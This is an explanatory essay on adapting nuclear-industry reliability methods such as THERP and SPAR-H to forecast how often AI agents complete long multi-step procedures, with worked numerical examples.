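# Forecasting AI success on long procedures with series-system reliability and human reliability analysis

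## The basic ideas: systems, steps and error probabilities

Reliability engineering estimates how often things such as pumps, valves, aircraft and power stations fail. Human reliability analysis extends it to the people who run the equipment. An analyst splits a procedure into steps, gives each step a probability of error, and combines those probabilities into an estimate for the whole procedure, adjusting for errors that tend to occur together and for errors that someone catches in time. The best-known version is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which researchers at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico developed for nuclear weapons work and later applied to nuclear power plants. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the operator being human, so a forecaster can also apply it to an AI system facing a long procedure, though the resulting estimate may not be trustworthy.

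### Series and parallel systems

A series system works only if all its parts work. A parallel system, also called a redundant system, works if at least one of its parts works.

If two parts each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of each other, the system's chance of failing depends on how they are arranged. In series, both parts must work, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the system fails 1.99% of the time. In parallel, the system fails only when both parts fail, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time. The series system therefore fails about 200 times as often.

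The word "series" is slightly misleading for steps in a procedure, because it means that every step must succeed, whatever their order in time. If a job counts as done only when two gauges are both set correctly, the gauges form a series system, even if two technicians set them at the same moment. An inspector who checks the work an hour later is roughly in parallel with the technician, because a mistake gets through only if the technician makes it and the inspector misses it.

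Both multiplications above assume independence, meaning that one part's failure leaves the other's chance of failure where it was. At the opposite extreme is complete dependence, where the parts always succeed together or fail together. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, set out formulas for both extremes. For the two parts above they give:

| Chance that the system fails | Independent parts | Completely dependent parts |
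|---|---|---|
| Series | 1.99% | 1% |
| Parallel | 0.01% | 1% |

Dependence therefore makes a series system somewhat more reliable and a parallel system much less reliable. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will slightly overestimate the series system's probability of failure and, in this example, underestimate the parallel system's by a factor of 100.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP handbook, contains an example of the second mistake. An operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and the system will work if either one is open. The chance of forgetting a valve of this type is 1 in 100. The valves are next to each other, and in the example an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other. The chance of forgetting both is therefore also 1 in 100, not the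 1 in 10,000 that multiplication gives, and the second valve adds no protection against this error. Most real cases fall between independence and complete dependence, which is why THERP has five levels of dependence.

### Fault trees and event trees

Once a system has more than two or three parts, analysts draw it. They use two kinds of diagram, which run in opposite directions.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Swain and Guttmann describe one from a study of American reactors, in which the failure at the top is that an emergency cooling system delivers too little water through one of its pipes. The possible causes are three mechanical failures and a valve left closed after a monthly flush of the lines. Any one of these is enough, so the four form a series system. The valve stays closed only if the operator forgets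 to reopen it and a second person either skips the inspection or fails to notice that the valve is closed.

Some made-up numbers show how the tree turns into a probability. Say the operator forgets 1 time in 100, and the second person misses 1 in 10 of those lapses. The human branch then has a probability of 0.1%. If each mechanical failure has a probability of 0.2%, and the four branches are independent, the pipe fails to deliver with probability 1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998), or about 0.7%. (The 1 in 10 has to be the inspector's chance of missing a lapse *given that the operator has made one*. If the two of them work side by side and trust each other, it could be a good deal worse than the inspector's general record.)

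An event tree starts from the first step and works forwards, branching at each step into the possible outcomes. The simplest one in the handbook has two steps, in which a technician sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate a sensor. The numbers are again invented. The set-up goes wrong 1% of the time. The calibration goes wrong 2% of the time after a good set-up and 90% of the time after a bad one.

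| Set-up | Calibration | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 |
| right | wrong | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 |
| wrong | right | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 |

The probabilities of the four paths add up to 1. The 1% is a basic error probability, the chance of error on a step taken alone. The 2% and the 90% are conditional error probabilities, the chance of error given what happened on the previous step. If the job needs both steps right, only the first path succeeds, so the all-correct probability (the chance that no step goes wrong) is 97.02%.

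The 90% does not affect that figure, because later errors make no difference when a single error is enough to spoil the job. What happens after an error matters when somebody can repair a bad set-up, or when only one of two steps has to go right. Much of the difficulty in forecasting long procedures comes from such cases.

Swain and Guttmann point out that multiplying probabilities along a path is always valid if each is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier steps. Mistakes come from estimating those probabilities.

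Analysts usually use the two diagrams together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the source of the cooling-pipe example, used event trees to trace what could follow an initial failure in the plant and fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system involved would fail.

### Error probabilities, hazard rates and time horizons

The number attached to a human step is the human error probability, or HEP: the chance that a person errs on a given task when it arises. The best way to get one is to count, dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for them. If technicians have reset a certain valve 2,000 times and left it in the wrong position 6 times, the HEP is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The same quantity for an AI system is the step error probability. (Sandia's researchers used to write "human error rate", and the R in THERP still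 stands for it. Swain and Guttmann dropped the phrase because some readers take any "rate" to involve time.)

Time does matter for some failures, though. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the reactor study, separates the probability that a device fails when called upon from the probability per hour that it fails while running. A pump, for example, can fail to start, or it can start and seize up later. The appendix groups human errors with the first kind and gives their probability per action.

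The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. It is the useful quantity for a long run of a pump or a procedure. Suppose 1,000 runs of a procedure begin, 900 get through step 50 without a failure, and 9 of those fail at step 51. The hazard rate at step 51 is 9/900, or 1%, because the other 100 runs had already failed. Dividing by the original 1,000 would give 0.9%, which is the chance, at the start of a run, that its first failure will come at step 51.

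A hazard rate can change over time. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course given at the Commission's centre, Kelly and Boring (2009) drew the curve that engineers expect of machinery, with many failures while the equipment is new, few during its useful life, and more again as it wears out. They then told their students that people do not follow this curve, and sketched a working day instead, with a "need coffee" period in the morning and a tired period at the end. The shape of the curve for an AI agent has yet to be determined. The simplest guess is that it is flat. The half-life model assumes this, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount.

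AI researchers commonly report a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. If a system succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter, perhaps a quarter of an hour.

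The hour in a one-hour time horizon is the time a human needs for the task. The AI system may take four minutes or a whole afternoon, and thirty steps or three hundred. A time horizon measures success on the whole task, so it doesn't show which steps go wrong or how often. To convert between a time horizon and a step error probability, a forecaster must assume how many steps correspond to an hour of human time and how the hazard rate varies over the task.

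### Where the method came from

Human reliability work at Sandia began in the early 1950s, when the laboratory wanted to know how much human failure reduced the reliability of nuclear weapons. Alan Swain and his colleague Rook refined the laboratory's model in the early 1960s, and Swain named it THERP at a Human Factors Society meeting in November 1962.

The method came to wide public attention with the Reactor Safety Study, which engineers usually cite by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which the Atomic Energy Commission started in the summer of 1972 and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975. It took about 70 person-years of work and four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since described it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates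 both how likely accidents are and how bad they would be.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, too short a record to measure such a low rate directly. The study instead calculated the rate from failure data on pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of operators' and maintenance workers' errors, using fault trees to combine them.

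THERP was meant to supply the probabilities of human error. Systems analysts identified where human action could affect a safety system, and human reliability analysts worked out what could go wrong there and how often. The resulting probability went into the plant's fault tree in the same way as the probability of a pump failure. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, insist that the human reliability analyst should never do this work in isolation from the rest of the team.

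Swain and Guttmann had been the human reliability analysts for WASH-1400. Its volumes included only summaries of their work, and readers had trouble seeing where the numbers came from, so the two wrote a handbook. A draft for comment appeared in October 1980, and the final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983.

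In the 1980 draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann wrote that most of the error probabilities in its tables were extrapolations, some from only marginally related tasks, and that others "represent our best judgment". They called this reliance on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs". A typical entry gives a best estimate with a range, such as 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02), and they think there is only about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside that range. Bell and Swain add that these ranges are also subjective and should not be read as statistical confidence limits.

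The handbook also intentionally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, such as sabotage. Its probabilities apply only to people who are trying to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

### The question for AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Such agents now carry out procedures of hundreds of steps. Someone who wants to give an agent a long procedure often knows how accurate it is on short steps, because short tests are easy to run, but not how often it would finish the whole procedure. The reactor study was in much the same position, with data on the parts and none on the whole. The question is whether the engineers' calculation can predict an agent's success on a long procedure from its accuracy on short steps.

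Estimates of step error probability will have to be more exact for AI agents than they were for reactors. The *Failure Data* appendix treats results accurate to about a factor of ten as adequate, which is reasonable for deciding whether the probability of an accident is one in a thousand or one in a million. Over 100 independent steps, a step error probability of 0.1% gives an all-correct probability of about 90%, while 1% gives about 37%. This tenfold difference separates an agent worth using from one that usually makes at least one mistake.

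Two differences between AI systems and plant operators matter most for the answer. The first is that error probabilities are easier to measure for AI systems. Swain and Guttmann observed that people never do anything exactly the same way twice, and had few counts of real errors to divide by the number of real opportunities for error. A forecaster can run a model on the same step thousands of times under identical conditions and count the errors.

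The second works against the forecaster. Two operators at a power plant differ in their training and in how well they slept, so one may notice what the other missed. Copies of a model share their weaknesses, so if one copy fails at a step, the copy that checks its work is likely to fail there too. The check then adds about as little protection as the second valve.

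## Breaking a procedure into steps and defining failure

Before multiplying error probabilities, an analyst has to decide what the steps are and which combinations of errors count as failure. Both decisions take judgement and can greatly change the forecast.

### How a THERP analyst proceeds

The analyst first defines the failure of interest. Swain and Guttmann analyze each consequence separately, so they estimate the risk of injuring a worker apart from the risk of losing money, even if the same slips contribute to both. The analyst must also reduce outcomes that come in degrees to a few. For example, a manual valve can stop anywhere between open and closed, but the analyst picks the one or two positions that affect the plant and treats each as a separate event.

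The analyst then does a task analysis, which is a table of everything the operator has to do. For each step, the analyst records the control or display involved, the action, and the cue for starting the step or confirming that it is complete. The written procedure isn't enough for this, so Swain and Guttmann want analysts to do the task themselves, watch experienced operators do it at normal speed, and then have them slow down and explain each move, because a skilled operator can make a badly designed control panel look easy to use.

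The analyst then lists the possible errors at each step. An error of omission is skipping the step, and an error of commission is doing it wrongly, for example by choosing the wrong switch or turning the right one the wrong way. Bell and Swain identify 27 possible errors in five items of a procedure for a reactor that is losing coolant through a small leak.

The number of errors per item depends heavily on the layout of the plant. One item tells the operator to close four ventilation dampers, whose switches sit among dozens of similar ones with nothing to show where the group is. Bell and Swain give it five errors: forgetting the whole item, or choosing the wrong switch for any of the four dampers. Another item covers ten valves and gets only one error. The operator thinks of the ten as a single job, and so will attempt all of them or forget all of them, and they are hard to confuse with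 anything nearby. (The analysis also includes an error that is missing from the list of steps altogether, which is that the senior operator forgets to send anyone to the valves.)

Bell and Swain define a task as an amount of activity that the operator sees as a unit, either because of how the work is done or because the system needs all of it to achieve some part of its goal. A list of tasks defined this way would be quite different from a list of hand movements.

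Finally, the analyst draws the event tree, with a branch point for each possible error. Bell and Swain extend the tree only along the path with no errors, marking a failure at the first error and considering later whether someone might have caught that error. This shortcut suits a job that needs every step, but if either of two steps is enough, the analyst has to follow the tree past the first error before marking a failure.

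### The same error in different places

Many real systems combine series and parallel parts. Suppose water can reach a pump through valve A or valve B, and must then pass through valve C. An operator has to open all three, and forgets each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. (The handbook applies its method to a parallel-series system of this kind; the numbers here are invented.)

| Valves forgotten | Probability | Does water reach the pump? |
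|---|---|---|
| none | 97.03% | yes |
| A only | 0.98% | yes |
| B only | 0.98% | yes |
| C only | 0.98% | no |
| two or more | 0.03% | no |

The operator makes at least one error 2.97% of the time, but the system fails only 1.01% of the time. Nearly all of those failures come from valve C. A reminder that halves the chance of forgetting C cuts the system's failure probability to 0.51%. The same reminder for A lowers it only from 1.010% to 1.005%.

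An equivalent job for an AI agent might be to make two backups of an encrypted database and save the key. The data are recoverable if at least one backup is sound and the key is safe. Say one agent spoils each backup 1.5% of the time and never loses the key, while a second agent never spoils a backup but loses the key 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, the first agent loses the data about once in 4,400 jobs and the second about once in 33. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy per step would rate the two agents equally, because both have an average error probability of 1% per step.

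### Choosing the unit for an agent run

Plant operators usually have a numbered procedure to start from. The record of an agent run is a long log, and there are at least four ways to cut it up:

- A token is the small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model produces at a time.
- A tool call is one command, file edit or search.
- A subtask is a piece of work with a result of its own, such as a script that runs.
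- A human-minute is a minute of the time that a skilled person would need for the job.

This example uses a hypothetical agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour job, and assumes for now that every unit carries the same independent risk of a fatal error. The first two columns of figures show how the error probability per step depends on the unit used as a step. The last two columns apply each probability to a longer job.

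| Unit | Count in first job | Implied error probability per unit | Count in second job | Predicted success on second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60,000 | 0.0012% | 150,000 | 18% |
| Tool call | 150 | 0.46% | 500 | 10% |
| Subtask | 12 | 5.6% | 20 | 31% |
| Human-minute | 120 | 0.58% | 240 | 25% |

All four rows fit the first job equally well, because the error probability in each was calculated to give 50%, but their predictions for the second job differ by a factor of three. A forecaster who picks a unit is assuming that difficulty grows in proportion to the number of those units, and one job isn't enough to test that assumption.

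Tokens are the worst unit for a step for most purposes. The same sentence can be worded in many equally good ways, so there is often no correct answer to whether a given token is an error. Tool calls are easy to count but vary in size, since one call may list a folder and the next may run a 200-line program. Human-minutes connect the forecast to published time horizons, but they don't correspond to anything the agent does, so a reviewer can't mark a particular human-minute in the log as wrong.

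Subtasks come closest to Bell and Swain's definition, and a forecaster can usually check whether each one succeeded, but somebody has to decide where each one starts and ends. Swain and Guttmann split tasks because smaller pieces are easier to match with existing data, and they accept that further splitting may be unnecessary if data already exist for tasks similar to the whole. A forecaster with good measurements of an agent on twenty-minute subtasks should therefore probably use subtasks of that length rather than divide them further just because the log is detailed enough.

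### Steps required and steps taken

Whatever the unit, a task can require far fewer steps than the log contains, because agents try things that don't work, read the error message, and try again.

Suppose a job requires 20 steps. Each attempt at a step fails visibly 20% of the time, and the agent retries until the step works. The average run then contains 20/0.8 = 25 attempts, five of them failures. Suppose also that each of the 20 steps has a 0.5% chance of ending up wrong without anyone noticing. The job then succeeds with probability 0.995^20, or about 90%.

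A forecaster who counted every failed command as an error would find a 20% error rate and predict a 0.8^25, or about 0.4%, chance of completing 25 steps successfully. The visible failures use up time and money, which can matter if the agent has a fixed budget. The silent errors determine whether the result is right, and they are much harder to find in a log because nothing marks them.

Measuring a task's length by the length of the log also confuses cause and effect. Runs that go badly tend to be long because the agent keeps trying to fix problems. If long runs of the same task fail more often than short ones, the extra steps didn't necessarily cause the failures. Forecasts should use a length based on the task itself, set before the run starts where possible.

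The tree also needs to separate errors that end the task from errors that the agent can undo. An agent that notices a bad edit to a file can restore a saved earlier version in a few minutes, but deleting the only copy ends the task. How often agents notice and repair their errors is a separate measurement, but the analyst has to decide at this stage which branches allow recovery.

Some irreversible errors do not prevent the task from succeeding. For example, an agent may finish a report correctly but also email a draft to the wrong person. That run is a success under the stated criterion, so the leak needs a separate analysis with its own definition of failure, just as Swain and Guttmann separate injuries from financial losses.

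### The objection to decomposition

Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, complained that methods like THERP have no objective rule for when to stop dividing steps into smaller ones, so nothing defines which unit a reliability applies to. The table of tokens and tool calls has the same problem.

His deeper objection was that a person's reliability may not be built up from small actions. Goals, beliefs and the pace of events affect everything an operator does in an emergency. Analysts who start from a list of steps tend to add these influences afterwards, wherever convenient.

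Dougherty borrowed the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and lapses, which are unintended, and mistakes and violations, which are intended. Reaching for the wrong switch is a slip, and forgetting a step is a lapse. In a mistake, the operator does what he meant to do, but his diagnosis or plan is wrong. In a violation, he knowingly breaks a rule. Event trees drawn from a procedure handle slips and lapses fairly well but are much weaker on mistakes, because a crew that has misdiagnosed an accident can carry out every step of the wrong procedure perfectly.

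A case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how wrong the labels on a tree can be. An emergency procedure called for an action that no plant had ever used. The operators held off because they were working on another remedy that they believed was better, and it worked. The regulator treated the decision as a violation and kept the plant shut for 14 months, and the utility later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. Dougherty thought their choice was the best available action, but a tree drawn from the original procedure would have marked it as an omission that ended in failure.

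Later methods gave context a much larger role. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995) applied a new framework to errors of commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then developed A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA). An ATHEANA analyst starts from an unsafe action, such as switching off a pump that the plant needs, and looks for circumstances in which a competent crew would think it was right. If those circumstances arise in 1 accident in 200, and half of all crews would then switch off the pump, this route adds 0.25 percentage points to the error probability, which an average over ordinary conditions would miss.

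Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, goes further towards treating the situation as a whole. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine general conditions, including the time available and the quality of training, and uses the ratings to judge how much control the operator has over events. Each degree of control has a range of error probabilities, so the analyst can make a first estimate without assigning a probability to each step.

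The NRC's later family of methods is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, still begin with the expected path through the procedure and identify the critical tasks on it. Their list of ways a crew can fail includes dismissing important data and choosing an inappropriate strategy, as well as skipping a step. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. It then adjusts the error probabilities for 20 influences, such as noise, staffing and training, and accounts for the chance that the crew runs out of time.

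In IDHEAS-ECA, the action fails if any of the five functions fails, so the functions form a series system. The method still divides a task into parts, but many of those parts are mental, whereas THERP's are mostly actions.

THERP's defenders can reasonably reply that Swain and Guttmann never claimed a task analysis would be complete. They wrote that even the best analyst can't foresee everything people might do, and gave the example of workers at the Browns Ferry plant who used a candle to look for air leaks. THERP analysts also account for context by adjusting error probabilities for stress, training and equipment design, and by making each one conditional on earlier events. Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the tabulated probabilities were for actions that follow rules, and pointed to a separate model for diagnosis in the final handbook. That model estimates the chance that the control-room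 team as a whole has understood the problem, given the time since the first clear sign of it.

Dougherty accepted that analysing the procedure is essential in a workplace like a control room, where procedures govern the work. He also admitted that the context-based approach could not yet produce numbers.

It's less clear that the newer methods forecast better. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) compared ten methods, including THERP and ATHEANA, with a list of good practices, but a method can follow good practice and still give inaccurate estimates. The objection to THERP is stronger where operators have to work out what is happening than where they already know what to do and only have to do it.

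### When the agent chooses its own steps

Agents are often in the first of those situations. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow website has to find the cause and choose a fix. It may rewrite a database query in one run and add memory in another. The two runs may have no steps in common after the first few minutes, so nobody can draw a tree in advance from a single list of steps.

The forecaster can still build the tree from milestones, which are states that every successful run has to reach, whatever route it takes. For the website, these might be that the agent has found the real cause, a change is in place, pages load quickly, and nothing else has broken. A person or a test should be able to check each milestone without knowing how the agent reached it.

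Choosing the plan then needs its own branch near the top. Suppose the agent picks an unworkable plan 10% of the time and never recovers from it, and with a good plan it has the 90% chance of success from the 20-step example. It then completes the whole job about 81% of the time. Better execution can't raise that above 90%, and a forecaster who tested the agent only on well-specified steps would have no data on the largest single cause of failure. Bell and Swain's worked example deliberately leaves out this kind of error by assuming that the operators have already diagnosed the leak correctly, so anyone who copies its layout for an agent needs to add a branch for diagnosis.

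Analysts can also run the agent a few hundred times on similar jobs and draw the tree from what it did, including actions that no analyst would have thought of. Reactor analysts could never do that with real accidents. But the tree may not fit a new version of the agent or a different kind of job. The agent's own account of its reasons helps label the branches, but it needs the same caution that Swain and Guttmann advised with human operators, who may not know why they did something or may want to mislead the analyst.

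Several signs suggest that a decomposition is wrong:

- The forecast changes substantially when the forecaster uses the same data with a different unit.
- Many failed runs contain no step that a reviewer can mark as an error, which usually means that the agent misunderstood the task or chose a bad plan.
- Runs keep succeeding after errors that the tree treats as fatal.
- The logs regularly contain consequential actions for which the tree has no branch.
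- Two competent people split the same task separately and arrive at very different forecasts.

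## Estimating how often each step fails

After drawing the event tree, an analyst must assign a probability to every branch. Reactor analysts usually take a general value from a table and adjust it for the operator's working conditions. A forecaster can often measure an AI agent's error probability directly, but the result depends on which steps the forecaster tests and under what conditions.

### THERP's tables

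Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, describe THERP as a task-matching method, in which the analyst finds the table entry that best fits each step. The final handbook has 27 tables for quantifying an event tree. The general value for an error of omission or commission is 0.003, or three errors in 1,000 opportunities. More specific entries cover tasks such as reading a meter, restoring a valve or following a written checklist.

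The analyst then adjusts this nominal value for performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely, to get the basic error probability. THERP's main adjustments are for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience, with multipliers between 1 and 10. For example, the multiplier for an experienced operator following a step-by-step procedure under moderately high stress is 2, which raises a nominal value of 0.003 to 0.006. For a novice in the same position, the multiplier is 4, which gives 0.012.

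Swain and Guttmann took their data from many sources, including power plants and their simulators, chemical processing, military and industrial records, and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks. They filled the gaps with expert opinion. Swain called the resulting values generic, meaning they don't describe any particular plant or crew.

Boring and Gertman use the example of a concert pianist to warn their students against applying an error rate to a task it doesn't fit. THERP's table gives a range of 0.003 to 0.01 errors per operation for routine, repetitive tasks. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes by their count, so at those rates a pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance. Even at 0.003, if errors are independent, the pianist would play the movement without a mistake only about once in 160,000 performances.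 The range doesn't apply here because a pianist's practised keystroke isn't the kind of operation that the table describes.

A forecaster can make the same mistake with a benchmark score. An agent's error rate on one-line bug fixes in small programs may be a poor guide to its error rate on one-line changes to a large program, even though a log would show a single file edit in both cases.

Boring and Gertman teach a screening analysis, in which the analyst first gives an error a deliberately high probability, such as 0.5, to see how much the system's failure probability changes. If it hardly changes, that branch doesn't need a more accurate number. A forecaster can use the same method to decide which of an agent's steps are worth testing.

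### Uncertainty bounds

Each nominal value in THERP is the median of a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the error probability follows a bell curve. The table also gives an error factor. Multiplying the median by the error factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing by it gives the 5th. With a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 3, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.001 and 0.009.

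A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. If EF is the error factor, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(EF)/1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). An error factor of 3 makes the mean 25% higher than the median, and an error factor of 10 makes it 2.7 times as high. The chance of an error on the next attempt is the mean, so an analyst who uses the tabled median will underestimate it.

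The bounds matter much more for a long procedure than for a single step. If all 100 steps of a procedure use the same entry, a mistake in that entry biases every step's estimate in the same direction. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 74% at the median of 0.003, but 90% at the lower bound and 40% at the upper one. Swain and Guttmann thought the choice of distribution was relatively unimportant, which seems right here, since any distribution with similar bounds would leave the forecast nearly as uncertain.

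### A worked case in SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) replaces THERP's many entries with two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. According to *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), the action value comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. Diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, even if it's only a decision to act. The guidance asks analysts to include both parts by default, because people in a control room rarely act without thinking first.

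SPAR-H has eight shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman note that the multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors also have a multiplier for better-than-usual performance.

Suppose a crew has to work out that a cooling line is losing water and then start a backup pump. The displays are poor, the procedure for identifying leaks is badly written, and stress is high. The pump's controls are clear and its instructions are good.

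| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Poor displays or controls | × 10 | × 1 |
| Poor procedure | × 5 | × 1 |
| Combined multiplier | 100 | 2 |

The action has an error probability of 0.002. Simple multiplication gives the diagnosis a probability of 1, which would make failure certain, and one more adverse factor would push it above 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction formula. If p is the nominal value and M is the combined multiplier, the corrected probability is:

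pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

The probability that the diagnosis fails is 1/1.99, or about 0.502. The crew fails if either part fails, so the failure probability for the whole event is 0.502 + 0.002 − (0.502 × 0.002), or about 0.503.

The formula multiplies the odds of an error by M, where the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. Subtracting the corrected probability from 1 gives the corrected chance of no error, (1 − p)/(p(M − 1) + 1). Dividing the corrected probability by this amount gives M × p/(1 − p), which is M times the original odds. In the example, the odds go from 1:99 to 100:99.

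The SPAR-H worksheets apply the correction only when at least three factors are adverse. With the poor displays and poor procedure alone, the combined multiplier is 50 and the uncorrected error probability is 0.5. Adding high stress triggers the correction, so the probability rises only to 0.502. If the analyst applied the correction in both cases, the probability would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. A forecaster working on AI agents should probably multiply the odds throughout, because the agents' step error probabilities are often too high for simple multiplication. For instance, if a condition multiplies errors by 6, simple multiplication would turn a 20% error probability into an impossible 120%, while multiplying the odds by 6 gives 60%.

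Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. If the crew is under stress only because the displays and procedure are poor, the analyst should leave stress at its nominal level. That leaves only two adverse factors, so the worksheets give the diagnosis an error probability of 0.5, or 0.34 if the analyst applies the correction anyway.

They suggest never setting a single HEP below 0.00001. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an HEP of one in a million makes little sense when the operator might collapse before finishing the job. The equivalent for an agent might be a server failure or an expired password. If the service that runs the model drops one request in 10,000 and nothing resends it, the step will fail at least that often, however good the model is.

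SPAR-H's estimates for whole tasks also don't necessarily carry over to subtasks, as Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*. An analyst who split one action into ten subtasks and gave each the nominal error probability of 0.001 would make the same job look about ten times as likely to fail.

### Shaping factors for an AI agent

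Most of SPAR-H's factors have a plausible counterpart for an agent, and a forecaster can vary several of them in a test.

| SPAR-H factor | Possible counterpart | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Limit on tokens or tool calls | Run the same step under different limits |
| Complexity | Number of requirements to meet at once | Add requirements one at a time |
| Experience and training | Familiarity with the software | Set the same problem in a common and a rare programming language |
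| Procedures | Clarity of the instructions | Remove a detail that settles what the user wants |
| Ergonomics | Quality of the tools | Replace informative error messages with vague ones |
| Fitness for duty | Length of the context | Put more earlier material in front of the same step |
| Work processes | Handovers between agents | Shorten the note that one agent leaves for the next |
| Stress | None that is obvious | |

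Some of these counterparts are loose. Whaley and colleagues say that people's performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. An agent doesn't get tired, but its context (the text the model can take into account at one time) fills up with old commands and results during a run. Long contexts might increase errors for different reasons from fatigue, so the human multipliers shouldn't carry over. SPAR-H multiplies the odds of error by 5 for a badly written procedure, but that number is for people in control rooms, and an unclear prompt could affect a model much more or much less.

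Context length, tool quality and ambiguity are the easiest of these to measure, because a forecaster can change one of them and keep everything else the same. Say an agent makes errors on 1% of steps with a short context and clear instructions, 2% with a long context, and 4% with ambiguous instructions. Multiplying the odds predicts an error rate of 7.8% when the context is long and the instructions are ambiguous. If a test of that combination finds 15%, the two conditions make each other worse, and separate multipliers will give forecasts that are too optimistic for the hardest steps. The forecaster can then use the measured rate for the combination. (With many factors, a logistic regression does this job. It adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds, and it can include extra terms for combinations.)

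Long contexts in real logs often contain earlier mistakes, which may lower accuracy themselves, so a test of length alone should add only error-free material. Vague error messages can cause new errors and stop the agent from noticing old ones, and the forecaster should count these effects separately. When a test uses ambiguous instructions, someone has to decide beforehand what the user wanted. Otherwise a reviewer may mark a reasonable interpretation as an error, or accept a wrong one because it looks sensible.

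### Isolated steps, real runs and the mix of work

The easiest way to estimate how often a step fails is to test steps in isolation. The forecaster writes a few hundred short problems, starts the agent afresh on each one, and counts the errors. This works well if the real steps look like the test problems. But in a real run, the agent reaches a step with a long context and files it has already changed, and it has often decided for itself which step to take.

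A forecaster can get closer to those conditions by counting errors in the logs of real runs. Reviewers will miss some, so the forecaster can plant known errors in the logs to estimate the share they catch. If reviewers find 12 real errors in 3,000 steps and 15 of 25 planted ones, they are catching about 60%, and the true number of errors is closer to 20, or 0.67% of steps. This estimate will still be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

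Another way to estimate a step's error rate is to save the state of a real run just before the step and restart the agent from there many times. This gives a precise rate under realistic conditions. The forecaster should choose the saved points at random, because picking them from interesting failures would make the agent look much worse than it is.

Either kind of estimate also needs the right mix of steps. Software engineers call this mix an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. The following figures are for a hypothetical agent and two hypothetical users.

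| Kind of step | Error rate in isolation | Error rate in real runs | Share of user A's steps | Share of user B's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 0.2% | 0.4% | 70% | 40% |
| Search documents | 1% | 2% | 25% | 30% |
| Change a database | 4% | 10% | 5% | 30% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of isolated steps of each kind would give an average error rate of 1.7%. With the error rates from real runs and each user's own mix of steps, the average is 1.3% for A and 3.8% for B. The benchmark is fairly close for A only because it includes too many database changes for A's work but tests them under easier conditions, and these two faults partly cancel. It underestimates B's error rate by more than half.

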